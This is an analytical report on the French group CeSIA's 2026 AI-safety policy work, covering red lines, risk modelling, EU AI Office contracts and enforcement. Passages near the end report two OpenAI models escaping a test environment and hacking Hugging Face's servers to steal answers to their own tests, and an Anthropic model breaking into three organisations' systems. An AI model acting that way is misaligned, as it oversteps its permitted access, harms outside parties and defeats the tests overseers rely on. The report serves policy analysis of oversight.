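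CeSIA had planned to use the workshop at UNESCO in Paris in February 2026 to seek a consensus on risk thresholds among civil society groups. According to Segerie's CV, the consensus was on "political bottlenecks" instead. In March, CeSIA and the research organisation FAR.AI brought Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers together in London to compare their thresholds. This was the meeting closest to CeSIA's original plan. Segerie says that the participants discussed harmonisation, but he does not claim that they agreed on a threshold.

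### The diplomatic plan for 2026

CeSIA also needed governments, so it planned to find a country in January to champion red lines, raise them at the Delhi AI summit in February, obtain a G7 statement in June, put them on the agenda of a UN meeting in July and secure a General Assembly resolution in September. It asked donors for at least $150,000 for the first half of the year. Nine days before the appeal closed, it had raised nothing, although Longview Philanthropy had recommended a separate grant of $2 million over two years.

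The campaign had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit. More than 80 countries sent delegations, but the final declaration contained only voluntary commitments. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" fifteen times in it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all just called for some form of international oversight, but the American government rejected global governance of AI "totally". CeSIA held a workshop alongside the summit with officials from the EU and several countries, including Japan and Brazil.

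France held the G7 presidency, which made it CeSIA's best hope for a government to champion its proposal. CeSIA wanted the G7 to prepare for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, to be used if a company crossed a red line or an extreme warning sign appeared. The request was modest because no government would have had to slow anything down yet. The French presidency said it wanted to work towards a global consensus on AI safety, but G7 statements need the agreement of every member, including the United States. In its late July newsletter, CeSIA reported no G7 commitment to prepare for a slowdown, though it would have had every reason to announce one.

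Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the UN Global Dialogue. Johnson, in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for common ways to test AI systems and measure risk. The closest thing to a red line in his speech was a proposed child safety pledge, under which no company would let its AI generate sexual images of children. The campaign's website has a similar example. CeSIA analysed the 1,534 written submissions to the Dialogue and found that 73 percent mentioned safety and that more favoured binding measures than voluntary ones. People who write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to support it, so these findings are weak evidence of what governments would accept. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, after the Call's deadline.

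On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It resembles CeSIA's fallback plan, a coalition of willing states. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". However, The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, the two things the Global Call had asked for. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

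CeSIA's most ambitious goal was a General Assembly resolution that would start negotiations by the end of the year. According to Al Jazeera, Guterres called on countries on 23 November, two months after CeSIA's target date for a resolution, to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He gave them a year, which puts his deadline almost eleven months after the Global Call's.

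## Risk modelling, evaluation and enforcement after the Code

While CeSIA sought common limits from governments, it also worked on a duty that companies had already accepted. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires risk modelling, in which a company traces how a danger could lead to harm. The measure requires "state-of-the-art" methods but does not name any. In November 2025 Segerie and a co-author argued that outsiders could therefore raise the standard companies had to meet by improving the methods.

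They chose risk modelling because they thought outsiders could add more there than elsewhere. The companies' frameworks were already decent, and many researchers were working on evaluations and safeguards. A Google Scholar search for "AI risk modelling" and its variants gave 123 results, against 2,620 for "AI interpretability" and 10,300 for "AI evaluation". These counts exaggerate the neglect, since security researchers do similar work but call it threat modelling. But the co-authors' own literature review, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude, found fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They thought nobody had rigorously modelled some of these risks, including an AI escaping from its developer's internal systems.

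### Whether a paper can bind a company

Segerie and his co-author overstated what the Code does when they claimed that it would, in theory, oblige companies to use a paper that advanced the state of the art, and that the AI Office should keep a company's model off the European market if the company refused.

The Code does not bind Meta, which has not signed it. Meta is instead subject to Article 55 of the AI Act, which mentions the state of the art in connection with model testing. The AI Office would have to argue that nobody can assess systemic risk adequately without good risk modelling, which is reasonable, but Meta could contest it.

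Signatories also have room to disagree. "State of the art" describes a field, and a single paper may be mistaken or too expensive to apply. The Code also expects companies to consider public information, including published risk models, but a company can consider a paper and reject it. The European Commission (2025) describes the Safety and Security chapter itself as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", and a company could cite that to defend the methods it already uses. The AI Office also does not approve models before release. It can restrict or withdraw them, but a Commission spokesman has said it would do so only "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

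A paper can still change what a company has to explain. If most specialists prefer a new method, the AI Office can ask why the company did not use it, and habit would be a poor justification. Segerie and his co-author seem to have recognised this, because they also proposed workshops and surveys to establish which methods experts considered best. This makes their argument much stronger, though it still depends on a regulator willing to press companies for an explanation.

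### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Risk modelling could also make companies' limits less arbitrary. Under Measure 4.1 a company can pick almost any test score as its limit, and without a risk model nobody can tell how much harm that score represents.

Take an invented example. Criminals try 200 times a year to shut down a hospital with a model's help. To succeed, they first need the model to produce working malware, which happens in 5 percent of attempts. The malware must then get past the hospital's defences, which it does 2 percent of the time. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

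200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2

That is one attack every five years on average. Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold of 0.3 attacks of this severity a year. If nothing else changes, the model reaches it when its chance of producing working malware rises to 7.5 percent, since 200 × 0.075 × 0.02 = 0.3. The 7.5 percent is the capability threshold. It is more useful to testers than the risk threshold because they can study malware in a laboratory but cannot count attacks that have not happened.

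Testers still need a way to convert a benchmark score into that percentage. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed one for cyberattacks. SaferAI asks experts how likely a model is to complete a step such as writing malware if it can solve a particular benchmark task. It supplements their answers with forecasts from language models, and repeats this for other steps and benchmarks.

The capability threshold depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. If a better model also attracted twice as many criminals, the threshold would fall to 3.75 percent, and the model in the example would already be over it.

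Disagreement among experts causes more trouble. Segerie and his co-author acknowledge that specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, differ about a hundredfold on some AI risks. Suppose that everyone in the example agrees on the number of attempts and on the malware, but that estimates of the chance of passing the hospital's defences run from 0.2 to 20 percent:

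| Chance of passing the defences | Expected attacks per year | Capability threshold for malware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 | 75% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.75% |

The estimated risk ranges from a fifteenth of the limit to almost seven times the limit. Averaging the estimates does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.02 and 2 is 1.01, which would rule out a release, while their geometric mean, often used for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, is 0.2, which would permit one.

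Segerie and his co-author concede that this problem may be fundamentally hard to solve. They argue that risk models bring different opinions together and make the sources of uncertainty clearer, and that structured ways of questioning experts can improve the estimates. The example partly supports them, because the whole dispute in it is about the hospital's defences, which somebody could test. Until then, a regulator would need a rule for deciding despite disagreement, such as requiring the risk to stay below the limit even on pessimistic estimates. That rule would be a political choice about caution, and would still be needed however much the modelling improved.

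Unprecedented events raise a similar difficulty, because nobody has data on how often they occur. Segerie and his co-author reply that AI progress will probably remain continuous, so researchers can measure important capabilities as they grow and update the risk models. This works for the malware step, but researchers can learn little from these measurements about how many people will attempt an attack, or how an institution will cope with something it has never faced.

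In its July 2026 newsletter, CeSIA used its preferred comparison, aviation, and pointed out that European rules for large aircraft require any single failure that could bring down a plane to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A plane flying without a break would suffer such a failure less than once in 114,000 years. Engineers can defend figures like that because they have tested the components and studied decades of accidents. AI developers are only beginning to collect comparable evidence. The same newsletter covered an incident that gives risk modellers at least one real escape to work from, in which two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to their own tests.

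Detailed risk models could also help attackers, as Segerie and his co-author admit. The AI Office can partly avoid this by commissioning work that it keeps confidential.

### Evaluating manipulation for the AI Office

Segerie lists himself in his CV as an "official evaluator" for the AI Office from 2026 to 2028. He says the work covers harmful manipulation, with a focus on risk modelling, and names Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp as the other consortium members.

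Commission records confirm that the contract exists. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, sets out six lots, including one on harmful manipulation, but names no winners, so CeSIA's place in the consortium rests on Segerie's account. The work described in the notice is consistent with that account. Contractors on the five lots that deal with particular risks are to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce risk models, scenarios "as well as corresponding thresholds". They are also to build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, carry out red-teaming on request and brief officials on new incidents. The six lots were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

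"Official evaluator" suggests a larger role than the "technical assistance" described in the notice, and the AI Office alone decides whether a company has complied. But the contractors give their proposed thresholds to the officials who enforce the law, which is a more direct way to have influence than publishing a paper and hoping that companies adopt it.

That makes CeSIA's two roles awkward. In July 2026 it publicly urged the Commission to use its powers, and its work for the AI Office was due to begin the same year. A company could object that campaigners for binding limits should not help to design them. The hospital example gives this objection some force, because a modeller who favours caution can change the verdict by choosing different experts or a different averaging method, without falsifying anything. The opposite danger is just as real, because CeSIA is small and a contract with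 the Commission gives it a reason to go easy on the AI Office when the office deserves criticism.

Yet if the AI Office excluded everyone who had taken a public position, it would lose many of the experts in a small field, and experts with ties to AI companies have conflicts of their own. CeSIA's position isn't unusual. SaferAI, which helped to organise the same July appeal, belongs to the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks described in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Bengio signed the appeal and sits on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest and requires them to sign declarations of confidentiality.

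Similar disclosure for contractors would deal with most of the problem. CeSIA can reasonably call for firm enforcement in general while advising the AI Office on methods, but not for a fine against a company whose model it is helping to assess.

### The Digital Omnibus

CeSIA also defended the AI Act against changes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it presented as simplification. CeSIA's newsletter *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from the simplification of the rules?") described the package as substantially loosening the rules on generative AI.

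That description conflated two sets of rules, so a reader of the newsletter could easily have concluded that the Commission was dismantling the ones CeSIA had helped to write. The package mainly delayed the other set, which covers high-risk AI systems, meaning products used in sensitive areas such as policing, border control or recruitment. Those rules depend on what a product is for, and many of the products have nothing to do with generative AI. As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over the makers of GPAI models.

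CeSIA's specific objections were stronger. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late, but CeSIA pointed out that Article 41 of the Act already allowed the Commission to issue provisional "common specifications" instead. CeSIA also objected to the Commission's proposal to drop a registration requirement. Under the original Act, a company selling a product for a sensitive area could conclude that the product was not high-risk, for instance because it performed only a narrow task, but had to record that decision in a public EU database. Without this requirement, outsiders would have had no simple way to find out which products companies had exempted.

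The final law kept the public registration, as CeSIA and many other groups had wanted. A coalition of civil society organisations had made the same demand in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. The high-risk rules were delayed despite CeSIA's opposition. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

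Parts of the final law were closer to CeSIA's aims. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. These bans are red lines in CeSIA's sense and cover two risks that the Code's drafters had left off the compulsory list. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) adds that the law clarified the AI Office's authority over products that a company builds on its own GPAI model, with exceptions such as policing and finance.

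### A poll of French opinion

CeSIA also wanted to show that the public was on its side. It commissioned a survey from the polling company OpinionWay and published the results in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8 percent of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42 percent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily.

CeSIA wrote that accelerated development united the French against it. The figures do not fully support this, because half the respondents fall in neither group, and someone content with the present pace is not an opponent of AI. The 42 percent also combines people who want a pause with people who want slower progress. CeSIA's 2026 recruitment notice cited the results without giving the wording of the question or the size of the sample, both of which can change such figures considerably. The poll also measures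 attitudes to the speed of development, and a person could want slower progress without having any view on how the Commission should enforce the AI Act.

### The letter of 9 July

As enforcement approached, CeSIA began to focus on whether the Commission would use its new powers. On 9 July 2026, it and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed, lists Virkkunen as a second addressee.

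The signatories mainly wanted the Commission to make full use of its powers over GPAI models with systemic risk. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes what is evidently the same letter, in which they asked the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the credibility of the rules depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". They did not ask for new powers or stricter limits, which made the letter easier for the Commission to accept than the Global Call.

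Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, so the organisers wanted their request on record before the first decisions. She thought the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, because only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission counted 34 staff in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and had proposed 38 more posts for 2027. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

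The Commission also had political reasons to hesitate. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the companies the AI Office would have to confront are American.

The letter appears to have received no formal reply. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies, which was milder than the signatories wanted.

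### Enforcement since August 2026

The OpenAI escape made the letter look timely. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the escape from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them more demanding than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

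The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised that possibility in connection with actual incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. This put automated AI research, which the drafters had removed from the Code's compulsory list, back on the AI Office's agenda, at least for discussion.

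Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. The two companies had earlier volunteered some documents, which the AI Office found inadequate. The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

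The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could prevent any penalty over these incidents. The lawyers in Constantin's account argue that the exemption puts the companies' internal tests outside the AI Office's authority. It cannot cover everything before release, because the European Commission requires providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It is also harder to invoke for a model that a company already sells in Europe. But if the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the AI Office could do little about one that escaped from its developer's systems, which is among the dangers that Segerie and his co-author had wanted researchers to model.
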